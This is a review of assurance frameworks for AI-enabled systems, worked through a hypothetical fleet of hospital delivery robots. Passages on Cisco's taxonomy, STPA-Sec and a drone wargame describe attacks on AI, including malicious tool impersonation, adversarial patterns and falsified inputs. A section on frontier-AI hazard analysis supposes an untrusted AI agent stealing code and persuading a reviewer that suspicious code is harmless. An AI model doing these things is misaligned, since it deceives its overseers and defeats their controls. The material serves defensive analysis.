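Burton and colleagues claim only that their extensions may partly close the gaps in assurance. Some uncertainty will remain because the systems and their surroundings are so complex. They therefore recommend a "reflective" approach, in which engineers repeatedly revisit the argument and are open about how strong each claim is. The extensions add to a safety case, so the manufacturer would still need another framework to build the case itself.

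### One claim for injuries, attacks and missions

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), accounts for attackers from the outset. They work for the US Department of Defense, the MITRE Corporation and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. They worry that specialists who work separately will miss weaknesses. In their example, penetration testers look for familiar software weaknesses but don't try altered inputs on the AI model. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't realise that an altered input could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews with that weakness in place.

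Kapusta and colleagues propose a single top-level claim that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. Their definitions draw on the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. Hazard and risk keep roughly their usual meanings, but harm includes failed missions as well as damage to people, property, the environment and society. They treat adversarial attacks as an external cause of risk, to be assessed together with other causes.

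The manufacturer could use this broad definition of harm to record both a collision and a day-long fleet stoppage in one register. That avoids the two competing definitions of risk in the EU's draft AI cybersecurity standard. The manufacturer would still have to decide how many late medicine deliveries are as bad as one injury, and would still struggle to estimate the probability of an attack that nobody has tried.

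In the first of three phases, the developer prepares an assurance plan. The plan describes the users' needs, the system's architecture, its stakeholders and its foreseeable misuse. It also documents the AI components and how they interact with people and other systems. It then breaks the top-level claim into smaller ones and specifies what evidence each needs, who will review the case and how the developer will maintain assurance after delivery.

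In the second phase, the developer tests the system, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. An early round of tests on the robots might show that a printed pattern hides people from the detector. The engineers would then retrain the detector and repeat both the attack and the ordinary accuracy tests, adding the results to the assurance case as they go. The phase ends only when the stakeholders accept the case for the top-level claim.

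The third phase lasts as long as the system operates. The developer monitors performance, collects user feedback, controls which versions are running and responds to incidents. It must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when it discovers unanticipated risks. Kapusta and colleagues expect retraining to be a common modification. The robots' manufacturer could therefore write its own rule for when a new detector requires reopening the case, whatever the EU eventually decides counts as a significant change.

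The framework is least specific about the hardest parts of making a joint case. Kapusta and colleagues do not prescribe methods for assessing risk, and they leave each developer to assign the roles. They require the stakeholders to accept the case, but the framework has no rule for resolving disagreements, such as when the security office insists on a login for the manual release and the nurses object. The paper has no worked example, and Kapusta and colleagues concede in the conclusion that practical use needs more detail on the steps and on how they fit existing policies.

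### Ratings and lists of attacks

Some frameworks give reviewers an argument, but Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025), in *AI Security Assurance*, describe an assessment that ends in a rating. They adapted it from their earlier work on IT systems and cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software.

The assessor starts by profiling the AI system's data flows, security objectives, ethical requirements, stakeholder expectations and risks. A "target of evaluation" then specifies which models, data pipelines, interfaces and controls the assessment covers. The assessor measures how well the system meets its requirements through requirements checks, threat modelling, security tests and audits. The system then receives an assurance level, ranging from basic, where significant risks remain unaddressed, to high, where controls are strong and little risk remains.

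This joins security to ethics, in the form of privacy, bias and transparency. The definition of security assurance that Shukla and colleagues use also includes resilience. However, they largely leave out accidents and do not list hazard analysis among their methods, so an assessor could rate the robots highly without finding out whether the detector recognises children.

A rating is convenient for a hospital comparing suppliers, but it doesn't show the reasoning behind it. If the robots met 97 of 100 security requirements, the hospital would need to know whether the signature check was one of the three they failed. Shukla and colleagues provide no formula for combining the measurements and no rule for resolving conflicts between requirements. They call for continuous reassessment as threats, regulations and technology change, but don't specify when to do it. They describe the framework as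 conceptual and plan to test it in fields such as healthcare and autonomous systems.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), from the networking company Cisco, describes possible attacks in far more detail and sorts them by the attacker's goal and method. The first release had 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Below these are procedures, the exact tools and instructions for an attack, which Cisco does not catalogue because they change too quickly.

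One objective is impersonation, and one of its subtechniques is posing as a trusted agent or service. In Cisco's example, an attacker registers a malicious tool with the same name as a genuine database tool but a higher priority, so AI agents call the malicious one. If the hospital's dispatch agent looked up patients' locations through the malicious tool, the attacker could send medicines to the wrong ward.

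A taxonomy like this helps engineers notice an attack they had forgotten, but it doesn't give them a procedure for showing that they have controlled it. A manufacturer reminded of poisoned training data, for example, still has to choose a control, test it, decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and connect the result to a claim about injuries. Chang and colleagues suggest that organisations map preventive, detective and corrective controls to each objective, but acknowledge that the first release does not include a comprehensive mapping.

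The taxonomy also covers little of what safety engineers mean by safety. Chang and colleagues define AI safety broadly, as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. But the safety part of the taxonomy consists of 25 categories of harmful content, from malware to profanity, so it leaves out failures such as a detector missing a patient. The taxonomy lists only one technique, with one subtechnique, for attacks on sensors and physical equipment, which are the attacks that matter most for the robots.

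The body of the report on Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* uses the code AITech-1.3 for prompt injection across several agents, while the appendix uses it for goal manipulation. Cisco also promises regular updates to the online version. Anyone who cites the codes in an assurance case should therefore record the version and describe the attack in words.

Cisco sells products in this field. In Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025), Chang, who leads the company's AI security research, calls existing frameworks "insufficient". Cisco's comparison gives its framework full marks on all seven criteria and no rival full marks on more than one. Cisco chose the criteria and awarded the marks, so the comparison is not independent evidence. Cisco (2026) has since mapped AI Defense, a product for securing AI, to the framework, but the framework can still be useful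 to people who never buy the product.

The framework has had some practical use. Besides the product, *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, 2026) presents use cases in securing models, agents' skills and the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools. These uses indicate that security teams can classify attacks with the framework, but not whether fewer attacks succeed as a result or whether it would help with a machine that moves among patients.

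### Planning to work without the AI

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, assumes that systems will fail and focuses on whether the service can continue. He wrote his AI Resilience Framework for financial firms, particularly in the UK, where regulators require firms to identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the maximum tolerable disruption. An accurate, fair and well-documented AI system can still be a serious liability if an important service depends on a single outside supplier and nobody has rehearsed working without it.

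The framework's five steps apply to the hospital without much difficulty. The hospital would start by listing every AI component involved in delivering medicines, including any that suppliers had built into other products.

It would then classify each component by how critical it is and how easily the service could continue without it. Shelby calls a component substitutable if the organisation could switch to another model or supplier, degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or manual method, and irreducible if the service has no workable fallback. The detector is critical but degradable, because the robots can run at walking pace on the scanner alone. That holds only if the fallback is independent. If an intruder could use the update server to tamper with the walking-pace software too, the hospital should treat the detector as irreducible.

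The third step extends the impact tolerance to cover wrong results as well as outages. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps responding on time while its answers get worse. The detector might miss more people after the hospital changes its uniforms, and a monitor that checks only whether the software is running would raise no alarm. The hospital would need to test the detector regularly on known images and decide in advance what miss rate should trigger walking pace.

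The fourth step covers fallbacks. Shelby argues that a documented fallback is not a control unless the staff and skills exist to carry it out. One of his examples is a bank that replaces a rule-based system for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old one. Another is a customer-service assistant backed by a staffed call centre, which is a sound fallback until the bank cuts the staff. A hospital that bought 200 robots and then dismissed its porters would have made the same mistake.

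Finally, the organisation considers together everything that depends on each supplier. A hospital might use one supplier's language model for dispatching, translation and record-keeping. The model might seem unimportant in each, but the hospital could lose all three services at once if the supplier had an outage or a breach.

Shelby covers attacks on and by AI only in outline, and his main measure is continuity of service. A robot that stops may count as a failure under that measure even when stopping is the safest response, and the framework has no rule for choosing between continuity and safety. The framework produces a register and a set of tested fallbacks, which could serve as evidence in an assurance case. Its three examples are stylised, so they illustrate the method without testing it. Shelby also accepts that degradation is much harder to detect in a model that a firm can reach only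 through a supplier's interface, and the hospital would probably use a language model this way.

### A combination for the robots

| Framework | One system boundary? | Accidents and attacks together? | Way to settle conflicts? | One argument? | Revision rules? | Tried on a real system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG argument with AMLAS | Yes, including the social setting | Mostly accidents | Yes, for ethical trade-offs | Yes, in linked modules | Regular updating, no set triggers | AMLAS on components; the whole argument only illustrated |
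| Causal models and reflective assurance | Covers system and environment | Written for safety | Not its purpose | Strengthens an existing one | Repeated review | Proposal |
| US defence framework | Yes | Yes, but no set method | Stakeholders must accept the case; no rule | Yes | Yes, with triggers | No |
| AI security assurance framework | Yes, the target of evaluation | Mostly attacks | No | No, a rating | Continuous, no set triggers | No |
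| Cisco's taxonomy | No, users supply their own | Attacks and harmful content | No | No, a list | For the list only | In Cisco's own product |
| AI Resilience Framework | Yes, the service | Failures of all kinds, attacks in outline | No | No, a register and tested fallbacks | Regular fallback tests | No, stylised examples |

The manufacturer will have to combine several of these frameworks. The US defence framework is the best outer structure because its top-level claim covers injuries, attacks and failed deliveries, and because it specifies when to reassess the system. Kapusta and colleagues designed it to sit on top of existing processes, so the manufacturer can reuse the hazard analysis and braking tests it needs for the Machinery Regulation anyway. Using it is risky, however, because nobody has published a worked example to copy.

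York's templates can supply the detail that the defence framework lacks. The manufacturer would use the system module for the robot as a whole and AMLAS for the detector, where there is at least some experience. The manufacturer would have to add a claim that the detector now running on the robots is the one the engineers tested. The evidence would come from the signature check, test attacks on the update server and records of which version each robot is running.

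Cisco's list is useful at this stage as a source of defeaters. For each claim in the case, engineers can search the list for an attack that would make it false. Shelby's fallback step should become a test, in which the robots run at walking pace on an ordinary working day and staff record whether medicines still arrive on time. Causal models take more effort, so the manufacturer might build one only for collisions. The manufacturer can leave out the security assurance framework, since the assurance plan already includes most of the same content and a rating would add little to the argument.

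The manufacturer still needs a method for analysing accidents and attacks together, and a way to divide the work, which the Safety-Security Assurance Framework addresses. It also needs a rule for conflicts between safety and security. The rule could be that no security measure may delay an action the hazard analysis relies on, unless the engineers find another way to prevent the harm. Under this rule, the manual release would have no login. The engineers could make it a mechanical lever that frees the wheels but cannot drive them, so an intruder would gain little by pulling it.

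A manufacturer that already has a York-style safety case should keep it and add the security claims and the triggers for reassessment, because rewriting the case would take a lot of work for little benefit. The hospital cannot retrain the detector or inspect most of the evidence, so it would do better to start with Shelby's framework and find out whether the wards would still get their medicines if every robot stayed in its charging bay for a day.

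## Dividing the work between safety and security teams

The frameworks chosen for the robots describe the work but not who should do it. Suppose the manufacturer employs eight safety engineers and two security engineers. It could merge them into one team with one process, or keep two teams that work in their own ways and exchange specified information at agreed times, called synchronisation points.

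Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, warn that safety and security teams that rarely speak find their conflicts late, when changes to the design cost more. They can also miss dangers that neither team would see alone. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, gives the example of the Aurora test, in which US researchers attacked a 27-tonne power generator and wrecked it in under four minutes. They got in through programmable relays, which engineers had installed to stop the generator connecting to the grid out of step. To spot that weakness, someone had to understand both hacking and power engineering.

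### One team or two

A merged team is more likely to notice such interactions. If the engineer who knows the laser scanner sits beside the one who knows the update server, somebody will probably ask whether the server can change the scanner's stopping distance.

Joint work takes a lot of time, especially for the scarcer specialists. Johnson and Kelly note that security teams are often much smaller than safety teams. Suppose a project has eight safety engineers and two security engineers. If each safety engineer ran one joint session a week, and every session needed a security engineer, each security engineer would attend four a week. One established method for comparing system architectures typically takes four days. Several major security patches can come out before a team finishes repeating a joint analysis.

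Merging also tempts people to put safety and security risks on a single scale. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) argues that this often hides real differences. Safety engineers are averse to risk, while security engineers more often weigh a risk against the benefits of taking it.

Separate teams can also challenge each other. If the same engineer writes and tests the claim that intruders cannot reach the scanner, nobody else is there to question it. A security team with its own manager is freer to say, a week before delivery, that the claim is wrong. But separating the teams doesn't guarantee that they will challenge each other, because each may assume that the other has checked the scanner's settings.

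*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a tidier division of work, set out in the technical report IEC TR 63069. Security engineers create a protected perimeter, and safety engineers do their analysis inside it. The safety engineers can then largely ignore attackers, but only while the perimeter holds, and someone with a stolen maintenance password is already inside it.

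A manufacturer with ten specialists seems better off with separate safety and security teams that have firm synchronisation points. A start-up with three engineers would do better to merge the work and pay an outsider to challenge it.

### The Safety-Security Assurance Framework

The Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), which Johnson and Kelly developed at the University of York, is a detailed version of the two-team arrangement. In their approach, called independent co-assurance, the teams keep their own methods and expertise, but each must know what information the other needs and when.

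The framework concentrates on interaction risks, which start in either safety or security and raise the risk in the other. Johnson's example is a firewall that blocks a safety message, such as a command to stop. The firewall is working as intended and the stop function has no fault, so neither team would necessarily record a problem. Johnson argues that running both processes well is not enough to manage these risks.

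The technical part of SSAF has five steps. First, the teams agree on shared goals, a vocabulary and the synchronisation points. They can keep separate definitions of "risk" as long as everyone knows how the definitions relate. In the second and third steps, each team separately maps its process and its argument, recording any gaps. In the fourth step, the teams meet to link their results. For the robots, they might link the threat "intruder edits the scanner's settings" to the hazard "robot stops too late". In the fifth step, whenever either team's findings change, engineers follow the links to see which claims the change affects.

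In an insulin pump example, Johnson joins a diagram of how the pump could fail to a diagram of how someone could attack it. The diagrams meet at one event, in which an attacker sends the pump a command. In October 2016, researchers disclosed three weaknesses in a real pump. Two of them, unencrypted messages and a weak pairing with its set-up device, opened new routes to that event. An engineer with no expertise in encryption could follow the link upwards and see that these two weaknesses undermined the safety claim about excess insulin. The link only shows which claim is affected, and people still have to decide whether to recall the pump.

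Linking hazards to threats can produce too many pairs to review. If the robots had 40 hazards and 60 threats, the teams would have 2,400 pairs to consider. To narrow these down, Johnson labels each hazard and threat with attributes such as timing, recovery or trust, and links those that share a label. In one exercise, a single threat to an infusion pump still matched five hazards. Johnson suggests starting with links whose source is most severe. That is sensible, but a team short of time might miss risks that start from less severe hazards. One of the new risks in the same exercise was that a low battery, a hazard rated only moderate, could motivate a targeted attack.

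Johnson leaves the number of synchronisation points to each project. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend holding them when the design seems reasonably stable, because a safe or secure outline can stop being so as engineers fill in the detail. For the robots, four might be enough:

| Moment | Safety team provides | Security team provides | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stable design | Hazards, and the functions that prevent them | Routes an intruder could take | Which protections the update server must not be able to reach |
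| Choice of security controls | Longest delay each safety function can tolerate | Delays and lockouts that each control adds | Accept, change or drop the control |
| Each new version of the detector | Accuracy results and the tests to repeat | Results of the signature check and test attacks | Release or hold |
| New vulnerability or suspected attack | Hazards that the affected parts could cause | What an intruder could change, and when a fix is due | Restrict, patch or stop the robots |

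The organisational part of SSAF deals with reasons to doubt the technical work. Directors set shared goals and responsibilities for the whole company. Project managers reserve people and time, preferably before the project begins. The engineers then carry out the five steps, using prepared questions at each one to examine factors such as competence, communication, cost and tools. These questions include who is responsible for the interaction risks and whether anyone has to judge risks outside their own field.

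The answers go into a second argument, about how much confidence the technical argument deserves. For example, the manufacturer might claim that its engineers found every route from the update server to the brakes. That claim is weaker if both security engineers were busy on another product that month. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly say a company should be able to show, for example, that it has set time limits for exchanging information and resolving issues, and that someone has the authority to manage interactions between safety and security. They expect companies to need a new role for this, similar to the systems integrator who makes sure that separately built components work together.

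### Linking IEC 61508 to the Common Criteria

In the same paper, the three researchers try out the linking step on two widely used standards. IEC 61508 is a general functional safety standard that many industries have adapted. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. They sorted 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 and 21 functional requirements from the Common Criteria into seven shared categories.

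One category covers resources and timing. On the safety side, it includes a guaranteed maximum time for a task and a fixed allocation of computing resources. The security side includes priority of service and reliable time stamps. Both matter to a robot whose braking command must not be delayed by a virus scan.

The researchers then linked requirements in the same category through a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability on each link depends on the state of the node before it. When a user marks a class of security requirements as violated, the network calculates how likely the system is to be in each of three problem states, which concern resources and timing, failure behaviour, and communication. In a fourth state, the system violates no safety requirement.

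This example of the calculation uses invented figures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the robots violate the priority-of-service requirement. A timing requirement has a 60% chance of failing if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. Before anyone investigates, the chance of a timing failure is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.5%. Once the security team confirms the violation, the chance of a timing failure rises to 60%. A safety engineer then knows to check the timing of the brakes without studying the Common Criteria.

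The network's quality depends on its links, which depend on expert judgement. Johnson and colleagues used grounded theory, a social science method, to make the sorting of requirements systematic and open to review. But a breach of one requirement does not necessarily cause a breach of another in the same category. The paper does not check the network's results against real incidents.

The network also cannot represent time, and its four states do not allow for several kinds of violation at once. An intruder on the robots' update server could disrupt timing, failure behaviour and communication in one night, and that is the event the manufacturer most needs to understand. The network could still help engineers sort routine reports, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to ground the fleet.

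### How Johnson evaluated the framework

Johnson could not try SSAF on a full-scale industrial project, so tested parts of it in separate case studies. In one, Johnson used the organisational questions to compare the safety and security guidance of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The two documents overlapped on culture, competence and governance, but had little or nothing in common on synchronisation, communication or settling trade-offs.

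Johnson then held a workshop with 12 of the regulator's inspectors. They reported that a nuclear site's safety case usually has a clear owner, but the person who carries out a security plan often didn't write it. Most of their comments on SSAF were favourable, but they thought its success would depend on how well its users communicate and that it might overload small projects. They also wanted simpler models and more clarity about trade-offs.

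In another case study, Johnson sorted 611 public comments on a draft code of practice for safety and cyber security, written by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body. Many commenters wanted to know where trade-offs arise and how to settle them, including whether safety should always come first. The framework's categories covered most of the material, but not how much risk an organisation is willing to accept or the idea of a named responsible person.

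The case closest to the robots was an autonomous infusion pump for a hospital's intensive care unit. A student intern mapped several attacks on the pump and linked each to the hazards it could cause. He borrowed ideas from SSAF without following it strictly. In a separate exercise on a generic pump, Johnson found three interaction risks that published security guidance did not list, including malware that stops staff retrieving patients' records.

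These studies are good evidence that the questions and links help people find gaps, but weaker evidence for the framework as a whole. Johnson designed the categories and also sorted the inspectors' remarks and the public comments into them, and the inspectors discussed SSAF without using it on a system. Johnson claims only "some utility" for the framework, whose stated aim is a more robust argument, not lower risk. The case studies also did not compare a merged team with two separate teams on the same system, so the choice between them still depends on arguments about expertise, cost and independence.

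SSAF helps engineers find conflicts but doesn't explain how to settle them, and it sets no time limits. The manufacturer could give these decisions to an assurance lead who belongs to neither team and has the authority to restrict or ground the robots. The lead would start from the rule that security measures must not delay safety actions, which is why the manual release has no login.

### An urgent patch

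Suppose a supplier announces a flaw in the robots' operating system and releases a patch the same day. Criminals are already exploiting the flaw elsewhere, but a full safety retest takes two weeks.

Gleirscher and colleagues observe that engineers rarely consider how security patches affect safety. The supplier may also provide the patch only as a compiled program, so the manufacturer cannot read what has changed. But delaying a fix is also dangerous. Six years after the Aurora test, only two suppliers sold a device to protect against the attack it demonstrated.

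The engineers need to finish only part of the two-week retest before installing the patch. They should test the scanner and brakes first, however urgent the patch is. The fleet works 1,100 robot-hours a day, so if the patch silently disabled every scanner and the robots missed one person every 40 robot-hours, it could lead to about 27 injuries a day. The engineers can test the detector in glare after installing the patch if the robots stay at walking pace, because the robots don't use the detector at that speed.

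The assurance lead should decide within 24 hours, in time for the early warning that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. The security team has to tell the lead what an intruder could change, and whether cutting the robots off from outside networks would block the attack. The safety team lists the safety functions that use the patched software and identifies the shortest set of tests that covers them. The lead can disconnect the robots and slow them down while the teams work, or if the flaw becomes public before a patch exists.

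The remaining tests need a deadline. If the deadline passes with tests unfinished and the robots are back at full speed, the emergency procedure has become a way to avoid retesting.

### A suspected intrusion in a corridor

If a robot's intrusion detector reports strange commands as the robot passes the doors of an operating theatre, stopping for security reasons can itself create a hazard. Johnson lists this among the common conflicts between safety and security. Gleirscher and colleagues likewise warn against responses that do more harm than the problem they address.

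False alarms make this more likely. Gleirscher and colleagues report that software that looks for unusual behaviour can spot some new attacks but is prone to false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 robot-hours, the fleet would make 400 needless stops a year. If one in 50 of those stops blocked an important door, robots would block such doors eight times a year, perhaps without any real intrusion.

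The robot has only about a second to react, so the two teams must choose its response during design, and the assurance lead must approve it before the robots enter service. The teams need to know which parts the suspect software can alter and where a stationary robot would be dangerous. If the software cannot alter the scanner and brakes, the robot could continue at walking pace to the nearest marked bay. If they may be compromised, it should stop at once and sound an alarm, so that a nurse can pull the mechanical lever and push the robot clear.

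The hospital's duty manager, who knows which corridors are in use, takes over from there and should decide within five minutes where the robot goes. An on-call security engineer then has an hour to examine the records and advise the assurance lead, who decides with the safety team whether the robot can return to service.

The arrangement is failing if staff routinely push robots aside and restart them without telling anyone. The hospital can check for this each month by comparing the number of alarms in the robots' logs with the number of calls to the security engineer, provided an intruder cannot edit the logs.

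### Evidence that would help an attacker

Johnson and Kelly point out that a transparent safety argument can show attackers a system's weaknesses. But secrecy is also unreliable. In 2014, the US Department of Homeland Security mistakenly released 840 pages about the Aurora test to someone who had asked about a different operation with the same name.

Suppose the manufacturer discovers that its detector often misses people who wear a certain printed pattern in dim light. Hospitals need to know about this so that they can slow the robots down in the evening, but an attacker could print the pattern on a shirt. The manufacturer could publish the lighting conditions, the miss rate and the precaution, and withhold the pattern until it has installed a better detector. Regulators and each hospital's safety officer should receive all the details, including the pattern, in confidence. The manufacturer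 must still declare any accuracy figures the law requires.

The assurance lead decides what to publish. The safety team explains who could be hurt without the information and what they would do differently with it. To argue for withholding a detail, the security team has to name an attack that the detail would make easier, since a general worry about attackers would justify withholding almost anything. A warning about a present danger should go out within a day. For other evidence, the security team could have ten working days to object, after which the manufacturer publishes.

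The two teams face a smaller version of this problem between themselves, because security engineers may not want to describe an unfixed weakness to eight colleagues. They can usually tell the safety team what an intruder could change without explaining how the intruder would do it.

Every withheld finding should have an owner and a release date. If withheld findings keep accumulating and their release dates keep being postponed, the security team has gained an unintended veto over safety information.

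## Analysing accidents and attacks together

At the manufacturer's first synchronisation point, the safety team brings a list of hazards and the security team brings a list of routes an intruder could take. To connect the two lists, the teams need a shared picture of how the system works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides one. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps, in which analysts decide which losses matter, draw a diagram of who controls what, look for commands that could be dangerous, and work out how each could come about. A security extension, STPA-Sec, also considers attackers in the last step.

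STPA is meant to catch accidents in which no part breaks, as well as those in which one does. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces a standard example, the crash of a spacecraft during landing, through the control loop. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors reported a touchdown, and the computer treated the spacecraft as landed and switched off the thrusters. According to INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. The software's requirements did not mention the false signals, and engineers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor. Someone who checked the sensors, the software and the thrusters separately could have passed all three.

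### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A loss is any outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. For the hospital, the main losses might be a robot injuring someone, medicines arriving too late, and patients' records leaking. Engineers use STPA to look for hazards that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as a robot moving too fast to stop for a person ahead or blocking the doors of an operating theatre. They then write a constraint to prevent each hazard, such as "a robot must always be able to stop within the distance it can see is clear".

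Neither hazard mentions a cause, so the two teams can agree on the list before they discuss attackers.

The engineers then draw the control structure, a diagram that shows which controllers can command each part of the system and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a program or a department. In the robots' diagram, the scanner commands the brakes, and a route planner sets the speed using reports from the person detector. Above them, the update server installs new detectors and changes the scanner's settings. The manufacturer's release team commands the server, and the hospital's duty manager can send robots to their bays.

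Each controller acts on a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls. The route planner's process model might show an empty corridor, and the release team's might show all 200 robots running version 12 of the detector. If the robots confirm that they have received an update but never report which version they are running, the release team cannot tell when its process model is wrong. Engineers can see this gap as a missing arrow on the diagram before they consider any attacks.

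### Finding the dangerous commands

For every command, the engineers consider four ways it could lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.

| Command | Nobody gives it | Someone gives it when it does harm | It comes at the wrong time | It lasts too long or ends too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner orders an emergency stop | A patient is in the way and the robot keeps moving | The robot stops across the theatre doors | The order comes too late for the robot to stop | The brakes release while the patient is still in front |
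| Server installs a new detector | Robots keep a version with a known fault | Robots receive a version that nobody has tested | Installation begins while a robot is moving | Installation breaks off and leaves the fleet on mixed versions |

The table lists the emergency stop as both a protection and a danger, so a security engineer who proposes stopping every robot after an intrusion alarm will find that danger already recorded.

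### Accidental and malicious causes

In the last step, the engineers ask how each unsafe control action could happen. Suppose a patient is in the way and the scanner does not trigger a stop. Dust may have covered the scanner's window. A technician may have set up a robot that carries a full load of linen with the stopping distance for an empty one. A busy processor may have delayed the signal.

With STPA-Sec, the engineers go through the same control loop again with an adversary in mind. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) used prompts such as tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and deliberate congestion of a feedback path. In the hospital, an intruder with a maintenance password might shorten the stopping distance, or flood the robot's internal network to delay the signal.

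The technician's mistake and the intruder's attack both succeed because the robot accepts any stopping distance without checking it against its speed and load. If the robot refused any distance below a safe minimum, it would prevent both. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue more generally, in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one fix may prevent both.

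A single fix will often address both accidental and malicious causes, but the engineers have to check each fix against both. For example, a second scanner running the same software would protect patients from dust on the first one's window, but not from an intruder who can change the software on both.

STPA-Sec also changes which fixes people consider. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, wanted security analysts to pay less attention to threats and more to the structure that lets a system become vulnerable. An analyst who starts from threats will ask how to keep intruders out of the update server. Their approach also prompts the analyst to ask why the server has any authority over the scanner.

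One weakness is that analysts consider security only late in the analysis, when they look for causes, as Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) note in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*. They could therefore miss an attack that never makes a robot do anything unsafe, such as the theft of delivery records. To cover such theft, the manufacturer can add "server releases records" to the list of commands. The boat team similarly treated access to the vessel's systems as a control action, alongside its position, speed and course.

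Analysts can also get stuck at this step or stop too soon. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for describing scenarios so that reviewers can see which ones are missing.

### Automating the search for attacks

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automates part of an STPA-Sec analysis for medical devices that use machine learning. These devices often take readings from other companies' equipment, which patients or hospitals connect themselves. For example, an app that recommends insulin doses might work with several brands of glucose meter. An attacker who alters a reading on its way from the meter can change the recommended dose without touching the app. *SAMD* deals with attacks of this type, which feed false data to a model already in use.

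The analyst gives SAMD a control structure and the device's documents. SAMD first identifies the technologies the documents mention, such as Wi-Fi or a particular operating system. For each one, it retrieves up to ten of the most recent entries from a public database of known vulnerabilities. A language model then discards the vulnerabilities that would not let an attacker alter data. For each of the rest, it describes an attack in five stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

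Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. It identified all 30 technologies in the documents. It selected 57 of 165 vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed 36 of these, or 63%. They also checked 22 of the 108 it rejected and found all 22 rejections correct. One scenario involved a device that examines retinal images for diabetic eye disease. An attacker exploits a flaw in a separate image viewer to change the exposure of the images, so the device misjudges how severe the disease is.

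About 32 of the 36 attack scenarios, or 89%, were marked accurate. The reported figure of 95.3% is an average of five device scores, which gives each device equal weight even though one had 17 scenarios and another had only one. Two other language models did the marking, and the researchers did not try the attacks on the devices. They still recommend that a person review the results.

Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that the work for the retinal device takes 5.5 hours by hand and about three minutes with the tool. Their timings for each vulnerability imply nearly nine minutes with the tool, which is still a large saving.

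The robots' manufacturer could use a tool like this to look for ways of feeding false images to the detector. The tool would be less help against an intruder who replaces the detector, since that attack does not involve false data. It would also miss any vulnerability that nobody has reported.

### A wargame with drones

Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested how well defenders can anticipate attacks with STPA-Sec. They imagined a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base, with one person supervising the swarm through an AI agent. A blue team, which knew the design, used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose defences. A red team knew much less. It worked out what any such system would have to do, such as planning a route and avoiding obstacles, and designed attacks to make those functions go wrong.

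Both teams listed the same four losses, but the blue team put injury first and the red team put the loss of sensitive information first. The red team also listed a hazard that the blue team had missed, a drone that nobody can control.

The red team came up with 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the real design. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 succeeded at least partly. Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed because the blue team had included tags that identified its own side. Another attack exploited the drones' practice of leaving their route to investigate anything ambiguous. The intruders could create a distraction in one place and enter at another, without hacking anything, and the blue team had no defence against this. A third attack used printed patterns to hide people from the cameras. Walsh and colleagues could not determine on paper whether it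 would work and said it needed practical tests.

Someone could play a similar trick in the hospital by leaving a few shop mannequins in a corridor, so that robots carrying medicines queue behind them.

The blue team missed about half the attacks even though it had the full design, so the manufacturer shouldn't treat a finished STPA-Sec analysis as a complete list of possible attacks. It is hard to say whether another method would have done better, because no team in the exercise used one. The result supports giving the analysis to a second group and asking them to find attacks it missed.

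### STPA applied to frontier AI

The control structure in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is a company that uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness in its own research. The loss to be prevented is the agent stealing the company's code. Mylius started from an existing safety case sketch for this situation and looked for causes that were not explicit in the sketch.

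Some of these causes were technical. For example, a command to clear the agent's memory might fail unnoticed because nobody checks whether it worked. Others concerned people and organisations. The agent might persuade a human reviewer that suspicious code is harmless. Managers might delay a shutdown to finish an important project, and the security staff might lack the authority to overrule them. The hospital's diagram should likewise include a duty manager who is short of porters and wants the robots back in service.

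The analysis is a demonstration on a published scenario, not a company's actual system. Mylius accepts that the earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

STPA does have an advantage for AI agents, because engineers do not need to decide at the outset whether an agent is faulty or hostile. If the hospital's dispatch agent shortens the scanner's stopping distance to speed up deliveries, the unsafe command is the same as if an intruder had sent it. The engineers can begin by asking why the agent can send that command at all.

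### Adding attacks to a failure table

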